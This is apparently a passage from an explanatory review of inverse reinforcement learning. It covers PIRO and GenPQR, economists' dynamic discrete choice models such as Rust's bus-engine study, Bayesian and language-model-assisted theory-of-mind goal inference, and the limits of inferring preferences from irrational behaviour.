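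Chen and colleagues recognise that C is often too large. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with an adjustable penalty that keeps each change near a chosen size. PIRO also improves the policy only partially between updates. The proof covers neither modification, so the evidence for PIRO comes from experiments. The table gives average scores from five runs for some of the nine tasks. Each method learned from one demonstration, except on the pen task, where each had ten.

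| Task | Demonstrator | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 997 | 991 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 508 | 281 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,425 | 3,536 | 14 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3,826 | 1,299 | 2,251 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −752 | −9 | −594 |

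PIRO did best on every task here except Hopper. ML-IRL came closest to it on the running tasks. This earlier method also maximises the probability of the demonstrations, but it does not limit how much the reward can change in one update. PIRO is slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL. The results for older methods depend heavily on how researchers run them. IQ-Learn reached 98% of the demonstrator's score on the humanoid task in Garg and colleagues' own tests, but 34% in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used different demonstrations and standardised some training settings.

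These scores measure only how well the trained policies performed in the original environment, though Chen and colleagues present them as evidence of reward recovery as well as imitation. They also examined PIRO's reward function in two smaller tests. When plotted, the rewards learned on a seven-by-seven grid closely resembled the true ones. In a simulated moon landing, a policy trained on the learned reward generally coped with added wind but sometimes failed. Chen and colleagues gave no scores for this second test.

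The next table sorts the published tests of these five methods by what they measure.

| Method | Tests of behaviour | Tests of the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | Navigation, reaching and peg insertion in simulation; dish and almonds with the jointly trained policy | Dish and almonds with a new policy trained on the finished cost function |
| GAIL | Nine control tasks | None |
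| AIRL | Four control tasks | Comparison with the true reward in small MDPs; altered maze; disabled ant |
| IQ-Learn | Control tasks and Atari games | Correlation with the true reward on Hopper; pictures of rewards in a grid and a maze |
| PIRO | Nine control tasks | Picture of rewards in a grid; moon landing with wind |

### Classification and regression

A different approach is to learn the policy first and treat the reward as a separate problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this with a method called GenPQR, which uses only standard statistical tools. It assumes softmax choice and needs one extra piece of information for each state, in the form

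Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), summed over the actions.

The observer chooses the weights μ, which add up to 1, and must know g. If all the weight is on one action, this is the economists' anchor action. The observer can also fix an average reward. For example, hospital records might show how patients in each condition fared on average without showing which treatment each received. The method then has three steps:

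1. **Classification.** Train any classifier to predict the person's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities. The result is the trivial reward.
2. **Regression.** Start with Q = 0. Repeatedly fit Q(s, a) to log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with the next action a′ drawn according to μ.
3. **Subtraction.** Set r(s, a) to Q(s, a), minus the average of Q in that state under μ, plus g(s).

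None of these steps involves searching for the best policy under a trial reward. The regressions also work from recorded transitions, so the observer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

The example with L and R shows how this separates the reward for an action from the reward at its destination. Suppose again that staying is worth 2 in X and 1 in Y, that both have an exit known to be worth zero, and that R is known to have no reward of its own. With the exits available, a softmax person chooses L 69% of the time, so the trivial reward is −0.367 for L and −1.181 for R. The trivial reward for exiting is −2.127 in X and −1.313 in Y. Without discounting, Q is −0.367 − 2.127 = −2.494 for L and −1.181 − 1.313 = −2.494 for R. Because these are equal, L has no reward of its own either. The person chose L to reach X, and this reward function correctly predicts a switch to R if the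 destinations are swapped.

The paper bounds the error in the recovered reward in terms of the errors in the classification and the regressions. The bound grows as γ approaches 1, and when the actions with the most weight in μ are rare in the data. It also grows when the demonstrator is nearly deterministic, because the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate.

The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that requires a fixed anchor action and learns part of its answer only from the occasions when the demonstrator took that action. Each method's recovered rewards were checked against the known rewards of a simulated environment. Both methods started from the same policy, which AIRL had estimated, so a test of imitation alone could not have distinguished them, and any difference in their results came from the reward step. With 200 recorded paths and a rare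 anchor action, DeepPQR's mean squared error was 2.60 and GenPQR's was 0.91. With 2,500 paths and a common anchor action, DeepPQR's error fell to 0.70 and GenPQR's to 0.60. When the number of possible actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

GenPQR can also use a second data set that records outcomes but not actions. With 20 actions and 5,000 such extra paths, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it used only the anchor action.

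In all these experiments, the demonstrator chose by softmax and the anchor action had a reward of zero, as the method assumes. If either assumption were false, the method would return an equally definite answer.

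## What had economists already worked out?

GenPQR's anchor action came from economics, where researchers were inferring rewards from sequences of choices in the 1980s. Economists call this dynamic discrete choice. It is "discrete" because the person picks from separate options, and "dynamic" because each pick changes what the person faces later. It belongs to structural econometrics, which tries to infer the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data can't show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax. It calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

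### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The classic example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), is much smaller. It modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. A replacement cost $7,513 to $9,499 at 1985 prices, depending on the bus, but an old engine needed more maintenance and could strand passengers. Rust used 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses, from records covering December 1974 to May 1985.

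The state in the model is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine has a running cost that depends on mileage, while replacing it has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles.

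Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things the records left out, such as whether a part had failed, whether a driver had reported that the bus was running smoothly, or whether the service bays were all full. Each month, such factors add one amount to the value of keeping the engine and another to the value of replacing it. Zurcher sees both amounts and always picks the better option, so his choices look random only to someone who can't see them. Rust preferred this to adding random errors to the optimal decision, because he thought it inconsistent to assume that someone plans optimally and then departs from the plan at random.

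Behaviour alone gives these costs in arbitrary units, so Rust used the known price of a replacement to convert them into dollars. For the newer buses, Zurcher acted as if the monthly running cost rose by $3.75 with every 5,000 miles (the figure printed in the paper, although the estimates in its table give about $3.91). For the older buses, bought in 1975, the increase was only $1.70. This difference explained why Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, although each replacement cost about 25% more. The running cost includes maintenance and the goodwill lost through breakdowns, which Rust lacked the data to separate.

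These estimates assume a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, so Zurcher gives next year's costs almost full weight. A model in which he considers only the current month fits the records nearly as well, but it requires the running cost of the 1975 buses to rise by about $70 per 5,000 miles instead of $1.70. Both models predict the same rate of engine replacement at the actual price, but the short-sighted one predicts a much stronger response to a price change.

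Rust concluded that Zurcher did look ahead. The evidence was fairly weak for the 1975 buses, with a p-value of 0.053, which Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recalculated as 0.078 after finding discrepancies in how Rust had coded the mileage. A broader version of the replication, described in its published data archive, covers all 12 of Rust's sets of estimates and finds essentially the same p-values as the original. But the test works only because Rust assumed a simple formula for the running cost. He acknowledged that if the cost can vary with mileage in any way, the discount factor can't be inferred from the records. The better argument is that $70 is implausible, but this relies on knowledge about buses rather than on Zurcher's choices.

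Few engines lasted beyond 300,000 miles, so the records also didn't establish how running costs behave at high mileage. To find out, Rust showed Zurcher the replacement rates that several formulas implied, and Zurcher chose those that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles.

### One formula, two explanations

Rust's model gives the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy IRL. Suppose that action a is worth Q(s, a) + ε(a), where the person sees ε(a) and the observer doesn't. Each ε(a) is a fresh draw from a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail. Apart from a constant that sets the average of ε to zero, the probability that action a is worth less than x is

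exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a)))).

The best action is worth less than x only if all of them are, so one multiplies these probabilities together. The product is exp(−exp(−(x − V(s)))), where

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

The value of the best action therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, and its average is V(s), the soft maximum from the soft Bellman equation. Action a is best with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the softmax choice rule.

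IRL reaches the same formulas without hidden factors, by finding the probabilities π(a | s) that maximise Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) plus their entropy. The solution is again softmax, and the maximum is again V(s). Kang proves that the two models agree at every step of a sequence when their scales match, so they are "statistically indistinguishable" from each other based on behaviour.

They can still differ on whether a change makes someone better off. The driver from Pair 1 takes the highway on 80% of trips, and the fitted costs are 6.93 for the highway and 8.32 for the local road. Suppose the city closes the local road, so the driver has to take the highway every time.

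If the trips on the local road were mistakes, the closure helps the driver. The average cost falls from 7.21 (0.8 × 6.93 + 0.2 × 8.32) to 6.93, a saving of 0.28 per trip, which is equivalent to 0.4 highway miles.

If the driver had good reasons for those trips, such as an errand on the way, the closure does harm. Rawat and Rust show that in the economists' model, the entropy term equals the average value of the hidden factors behind the chosen actions. For an 80–20 split that term is 0.50, so the true average cost was 7.21 − 0.50 = 6.71. The closure raises it by 0.22, equivalent to about 0.3 highway miles.

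If the entropy term represents a preference for randomness, the harm is again 0.22. Rawat and Rust doubt this reading, because people normally care about a policy only for the rewards it brings. They also mention a result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options. Matějka and McKay's model describes a single choice, not a sequence.

This matters when a policy removes an option, adds one or overrides the person's choice, though not for predicting which road the driver takes. In those cases the observer needs other evidence, such as whether the driver stopped for an errand.

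Both models also have the weakness of treating the randomness in one month as unrelated to that in the next, when an engine that sounds bad in May will probably sound bad in June. Rust tested this assumption by checking whether one month's decision helped to predict the next month's, given the mileage. He found no strong evidence of a link for the 1975 buses, but he did for the newer ones (p = 0.004).

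### Two ways to estimate the costs

Rust's algorithm, the nested fixed point method, has the same structure as maximum entropy IRL:

1. Guess the replacement cost and the rate at which the running cost rises.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the value of keeping and of replacing the engine in every mileage band.
3. Use softmax to calculate how probable Zurcher's actual decisions were.
4. Adjust the guess to make them more probable, and return to step 2.

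Rust programmed this on an IBM PC, which took about four minutes to evaluate one guess on all of the roughly 16,000 monthly records. Solving the equation took about a quarter of that time. But the work in step 2 grows with the cube of the number of states, so the method soon becomes impractical as problems get larger.

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the equation again for every guess. Its solution is needed only to predict what the person will do later, and the records already show what people do in each state. Rawat and Rust set out the method for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

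1. Estimate from the records how often the person takes each action in each state, and how often each next state follows.
2. For each state and action, calculate the expected future total of every feature if the person carries on in the same way. Calculate the expected total of the hidden factors too, using −log π(a | s) for each later action.
3. The value of an action is now the feature totals times the unknown weights, plus the hidden total. Find the weights that make the observed choices most probable under softmax.

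The totals in step 2 are the feature counts that Abbeel and Ng matched in 2004, calculated separately for each starting state and action. They don't depend on the weights, so they only need to be calculated once. But errors in step 1 carry through to the weights, and the frequencies are unreliable for rare states. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by using the fitted weights to recalculate the action probabilities and then repeating the later steps. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point method applied to the choices.

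### Learning from observed transitions

Both methods need the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when there are many states. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) adapted the Hotz–Miller method so that it doesn't need them, using a reinforcement learning technique called temporal-difference learning. A feature's total from this month onwards must equal this month's amount plus the discounted total from next month onwards. Since the records show which state came next, a regression can find totals that satisfy this equation on average. A further step makes the final weights less sensitive to errors in the totals. According to Rawat and Rust, the adapted method is less precise than the nested fixed point method when the researcher knows the mathematical form of the transition probabilities, but it can be more precise when that form has to be very flexible.

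Enoch Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain (2025) used neural networks instead, in a method called GLADIUS. They had to deal with a problem that arises whenever outcomes are random. For the commuter at the junction, the highway costs 10 on a clear morning and 40 in a jam, for an average of 16. Even this correct average is wrong by 6 on clear mornings and by 24 on jammed ones, so its mean squared error is 144. A network trained to minimise squared error can reduce this figure by assigning clear and jammed roads values that are too close together. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, and uses it to subtract the part of the error due to chance. The method still needs an anchor action. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain proved that it converges to the right answer if the networks can represent the true values.

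Both methods still assume that people know the real transition probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations. They need it because the data record which state came next but don't record what the person expected to happen.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

A model of this kind makes many assumptions, and researchers often adjust it until it fits their data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin found a harder test in Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003), later published as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), they fitted their model only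 to families who had received no payments, which meant the control group and the treatment group before the programme began.

In the model, couples decide each year whether to try for another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. None of the families in the data had received a subsidy, but a child at school gives up a wage, and wages varied. Todd and Wolpin used this variation to estimate how parents trade income against schooling. They then added the subsidy to the income of families with children in school and calculated what the parents would do.

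In the 2003 version, the model predicted 74.9% attendance among girls aged 12 to 15 in the treatment group, and actual attendance was 74.4%. For boys, the figures were 77.1% and 76.3%. The subsidy's effect is a stricter test, because the model underestimated attendance without the subsidy by a few percentage points. For girls, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 points from the treatment group's starting level, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. For boys, the model predicted an effect of similar size, but the experimental effect was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age.

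Todd and Wolpin then compared programmes that Mexico had not tried. They calculated that paying only for grade 6 and above, at higher rates but the same total cost, would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter. An unconditional grant of 5,000 pesos a year would produce about a fifth of the original gain, at roughly ten times the cost. The experiment supports these calculations only indirectly, because it tested a single payment schedule.

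In 2026, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang applied the same kind of test to adversarial IRL. They studied readers of serialised fiction, included the text of each chapter in the state, and used giving up the story as the anchor action. Rawat and Rust report that the model, fitted to the control group in a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

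### Mistaken beliefs about tennis serves

Rational expectations can fail even among experts with plenty of practice. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, John Rust and Kin-Ping Wong reversed the usual problem by fixing the reward and inferring servers' beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that it is reasonable to assume a professional server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The state is the score in points, and the action is the direction of the serve. The researchers looked for the beliefs about each direction's chance of success that would make the server's choices optimal. To get a definite answer, they had to restrict these beliefs to a formula with few unknowns. They concluded that professionals serve suboptimally because their beliefs about these chances are distorted.

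This conclusion depends on having the right reward. A server who avoids a good serve to surprise the opponent later in the match would seem to underestimate that serve. But tennis, unlike commuting, at least has a scoreboard that shows what the players are trying to achieve.

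## How do models of human mind-reading infer goals and beliefs?

The tennis researchers could assume what a server wanted and work out what the server believed. An observer usually knows neither, yet people infer both from a few seconds of behaviour, as when they see someone stop in the street, turn round and run back. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. According to one account, inverse planning, the observer considers how a sensible person would act with each possible goal and set of beliefs, and asks which combination would have led to the observed actions.

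Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, described how people interpret others' actions as inverting a probabilistic model of rational action, which is closely related to IRL. But unlike IRL researchers, they wanted to predict what human observers conclude, whether or not the conclusion is right. Computer scientists have since turned the same models into methods for machines.

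### Inferring a goal

If the person can see everything that matters, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

This same calculation predicted where Pittsburgh taxis were going. The first factor on the right comes from a model of planning, usually softmax choice, and the second is the prior.

Suppose someone stands in the middle of a long corridor, with a kitchen at the left end and a library at the right, and each step has a reward of −1. For a person who wants the kitchen, a step left shortens the remaining walk by one and a step right lengthens it by one, so the two options differ in value by 2. With β = 1, this person steps left with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 0.88, while a person who wants the library steps left with probability 0.12. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person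 wants the kitchen is 0.88 after one step left. After two steps left, the odds are exp(4) to 1, or a probability of 0.98.

If the third step is to the right, the odds fall back to exp(2), and the kitchen is still the most likely goal, with a probability of 0.88. Many observers would instead suspect a change of mind. Assuming a 25% chance before each new step that the person picks a goal afresh allows for this, and lowers the kitchen's probability to 0.43. A cruder rule that uses only the latest step gives 0.12.

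In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested which of these assumptions comes closest to human judgement. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated "aliens" move through mazes with three marked goals and a wall. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Where the wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to goal B, an alien that walked round the wall probably wasn't heading for B. Even when the alien's latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, people who had seen it go round rated A nearly twice as likely.

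In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Assumption in the model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
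|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The goal can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single model did best in every experiment. The model that allowed the goal to change did best in the first two, but it predicted future routes poorly because it treated a repeated detour as a series of arbitrary changes of goal. People, by contrast, saw an alien pass through the same square from several starting points and concluded that it meant to go there. The crude rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most of the paths pointed clearly at one goal. It failed mainly where the alien had gone round a wall that had a gap in it.

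The viewers had also been told that the aliens were intelligent and had goals. In ordinary life, an observer may first have to decide whether a movement has any purpose.

### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Suppose someone walks past an open sandwich shop to a noodle bar round the corner, finds it closed, comes back and buys a sandwich. The purchase alone suggests that the person prefers sandwiches. A more careful observer considers four possibilities, because the person may prefer either food and may expect the noodle bar to be open or closed. Let the preferred food be worth 4 points and the other 2, with 1 point subtracted for the walk each way.

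A person who prefers noodles and expects the bar to be open values walking on at 4 − 1 = 3, against 2 for buying a sandwich at once. In the other three cases, walking on is worth 2 less than buying the sandwich. With β = 1, the person therefore walks on with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.12 in each of the others. If all four cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person walk on raises the probability of the first to 0.67 and lowers the others to 0.11 each. The probability that the person prefers noodles is then 0.67 + 0.11 = 0.78, even though they ate a sandwich. Buying the sandwich adds no evidence, because nothing else was available.

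An observer who assumed that the person knew the noodle bar was closed would learn nothing about their tastes, since the walk would be equally odd for either preference. Someone who walks to a closed shop may still want what it sells, but an observer can infer this only by treating beliefs and desires as separate unknowns. Separating them also helps the observer predict that the person will probably walk to the noodle bar again when they expect it to be open.

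Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, gave the general version, which they call Bayesian theory of mind. It uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. For a single action A,

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

Here S is the situation, O is what the person sees, D is what they desire, and B₀ and B₁ are their beliefs before and after looking. The terms, from right to left, correspond to the observer's steps. The observer starts with a prior, works out what is in the person's line of sight, updates its model of the person's beliefs, and uses softmax to find how probable the action is. For a longer path, the observer repeats the last three steps after every move.

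The first experiment showed animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, the student can see a Korean food truck from the office but walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appeared.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. When they assumed instead that walking took no effort, the correlations were 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A formula based only on the student's movements, with ten fitted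 weights, did worse than the full model on desires (0.62) but almost as well on beliefs (0.77).

Despite the correlation of 0.91, the model captured only how people interpret each kind of path, not how they respond to small changes in the map. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no remaining correlation with the human ratings (0.07).

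A second experiment tested what people can infer about the world from someone's behaviour. The 176 participants saw 19 paths taken by a person looking for the best available food cart. They knew the person's order of preference but couldn't see the carts, and had to infer where each one was. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, and the movement formula's was 0.61.

All these correlations measure agreement with human judges, not whether the inferred goals are correct. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there was no real favourite food to check against. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, and they warn that people may assume rationality in settings where others don't plan well. A model that makes the same assumption will make the same errors. If the person at the noodle bar walks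 there every Tuesday out of habit, the model and the judges may both wrongly infer a craving for noodles.

A better test requires knowing the goal independently. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) met this requirement because a computer controlled the player whose goal people had to infer. In its treasure hunt, each participant could either search for a hidden amulet or watch the other player for one step, which carried a smaller penalty. The other player knew where the amulets were, but might be looking for a different treasure.

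The model inferred the other player's goal and watched only when this was likely to save effort. Its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with the 206 participants' actual watching times. It completed the hunts at an average cost of 76.7 points, close to the human average of 77.4. The average was 83.7 for a version that assumed both players had the same goal. Inferring the goal was therefore useful, at least when the other player was a computer that was pursuing one.

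### Costs and rewards

The corridor and food-truck models assume the observer knows the cost of each step. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues dropped this assumption in the naive utility calculus, which holds that people explain each other's actions as trade-offs between rewards and costs, and infer both together. In one of their tasks, people watch an astronaut cross different kinds of terrain on the way to a space station, sometimes picking up care packages. An astronaut who leaves a package on the far side of a swamp may not want it, or may want it but strongly dislike crossing swamps.

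Observing several trips can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that a step on firm ground costs 1 and that the astronaut chooses optimally. On the first trip, the astronaut takes six steps round the swamp instead of two through it, so each swamp step must cost at least 3. On the second, the astronaut has no way round and detours through two squares of swamp to fetch an orange package, which must therefore be worth at least 6. On the third, the astronaut leaves a white package in the same place, so it must be worth no more than the orange one. If the astronaut instead chooses by softmax, the trips make these limits probable rather than certain. The known cost of a step on firm ground sets the scale, just as the known price of an engine did for Harold Zurcher.

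### Goals that the person fails to reach

Children as young as 18 months will help an adult whose plan has failed, which suggests that they can infer a goal the adult never reached. Softmax choice doesn't explain this well. It assumes that a person knows the value of every option and occasionally picks a worse one, whereas many plans fail because the person didn't think far enough ahead.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the error into the planning. Their simulated agent acts as follows:

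1. **Draw a search budget.** The budget is the number of possible future states that the agent examines before it moves. It varies at random, and very long searches are rare.
2. **Search.** The agent uses a noisy version of A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. It explores a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/T), where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and T sets the amount of noise.
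3. **Act on a partial plan.** When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the most recent state it selected, which will usually be a promising one.
4. **Plan again.** It does so when it reaches the end of the partial plan or when something unexpected happens.

One of their examples is a maze with gems behind locked doors. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but it needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem. Suppose an agent who wants the blue gem has a 40% chance of opening the door because it stops planning too early to notice this problem, while an agent who wants the red gem has only a 2% chance of opening it. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, opening the door raises the probability of the blue gem to 95%. An observer who assumed that agents plan completely would expect either agent to open the door only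 by a slip, and would learn nothing about the goal if slips were equally likely for both.

To find the goal, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit, drops unlikely ones, and revises others from around the point where they went wrong. It extends a plan only when the observed actions have reached its end, which avoids the repeated planning that slows Bayesian IRL. Across a range of planning tasks, the algorithm was more accurate than a Bayesian IRL baseline and often needed orders of magnitude less computation.

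The model covers mistakes that come from too little search. It doesn't cover systematic biases, which can persist however long a person thinks.

### Adding a language model

For all these models, someone has to list the possible goals, beliefs and actions and describe the environment in code. That is manageable for a maze but not for an ordinary conversation or a kitchen. In several systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model does part of this work, and a separate Bayesian calculation assigns probabilities to the hypotheses.

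Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had a language model list 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimate the probability of each action under each hypothesis. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each hypothesis was. They adapted their first test from a food-truck task in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. A person walks towards a Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed and goes back to a Chinese one, passing up an open Mexican restaurant. The best explanation is that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The full method gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. On its own, the same language model, GPT-4o, gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step.

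In a less restricted test, a character, Alice, liked Thai and Indian food but chose it at only one of four meals, because she was ill or had limited options at the other three. The method gave a probability of 37.1% to the two hypotheses that matched Alice's tastes, compared with 4.7% for the language model alone, which mostly inferred that she liked plain or comfort food. The arithmetic was an important part of the method, as the smaller language models did much worse when the researchers asked them to apply Bayes' rule themselves.

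The language model can also write the whole planning model. LIRAS, the system presented in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn written instructions and pictures into code, then runs an extended version of Zhi-Xuan's algorithm on that code. In one maze, the researchers changed the rules so that a key could open every door of its colour instead of only one. People and LIRAS then both rated two gems as almost equally likely goals, while the language models working alone still rated one as more likely.

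Most of the improvement came from the Bayesian step. When Gemini was given the finished code but had to work out the answers itself, it did about as badly on the food trucks and the astronaut as it had without the code. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, did better when asked directly. It came slightly closer than LIRAS to human ratings of terrain costs (0.80 against 0.75) but was far behind on the astronaut's rewards (0.33 against 0.87). The standard was again agreement with people, because Ying and colleagues hold that such questions have no "ground-truth" answer.

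Some other tests do have an answer key. MMToM-QA, a benchmark of 600 two-choice questions, uses videos and descriptions of a simulated person searching for things in an apartment. Half the questions ask what the person believes, and half ask what they are looking for. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used language models to estimate how probable each action would be for a person with a given goal and belief. Training a very large model for this is expensive, so they trained a small one and transferred the effect:

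adjusted probability ∝ large model's probability × (trained small model's probability / untrained small model's probability).

If training doubles the small model's probability that someone who wants milk will open the fridge, the system also doubles the large model's probability for that action, then rescales the large model's probabilities so that they sum to 1. The system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, while people answered 93.0% correctly.

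Such systems can also go wrong by assuming that a character knows something only the observer knows. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* by keeping a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. In one of their examples, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, but it isn't there. Jessica was trying to help if she believed it was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him if she believed it was on the table.

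In a controlled test, someone moved an object without a character seeing it. Adding the separate records raised the system's accuracy about the character's belief from 22% to 99%, while its accuracy about the object's real location stayed at 100%.

The table compares language models asked directly with the same models used inside a Bayesian method.

| Test | Language model | Asked directly | Inside the method |
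|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA goal questions, Gelpí and colleagues | GPT-4 | 34.0% | 67.5% |
| MMToM-QA goal questions, Liao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 91.3% |
| MMToM-QA belief questions, Liao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Food trucks, correlation with people on desires, Ying and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Food trucks, correlation with people on beliefs, Ying and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.80 |
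| Astronaut, correlation with people on rewards, Ying and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.11 | 0.87 |

On its own, GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at inferring goals in MMToM-QA, where guessing would get half the questions right. Within the method, it scored 91.3% on goals, slightly above the human score of 88.5%. Some of the method's advantage over language models alone may disappear as the models improve. When asked directly about beliefs, GPT-4o got only 55.7% of the questions right, while GPT-5.4 got almost all of them right without any Bayesian calculation.

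The simulated people in these videos are always looking for something, which also makes their goals easier to infer than a real person's. A machine that has to decide whether to act on an inferred goal needs an estimate of how likely that goal is to be wrong. Liao and colleagues caution that their system's final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities, so goals scored at 0.9 may not be right nine times out of ten.

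## Can preferences be inferred from people who make mistakes?

Most of the methods so far start from a behavioural model, such as perfect optimality or softmax choice, and infer the reward function from it. But people's mistakes are often systematic rather than random. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, an observer who assumes softmax choice will conclude that this person wants to smoke. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an observer can't infer both the mistakes and the wishes from behaviour alone.

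They call the behavioural model a planner, meaning a rule p that turns a reward function R into a policy. If the observer knows the policy π perfectly, any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits. Suppose a commuter takes the highway every morning, which averages 16 minutes, and never the back streets, which take 20. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine that served this reward would do |
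|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | Short trips are good | Take the fastest route |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | Long trips are good | Take the slowest route |
| Indifferent: takes the highway whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for everything else | Copy the commuter, mistakes included |

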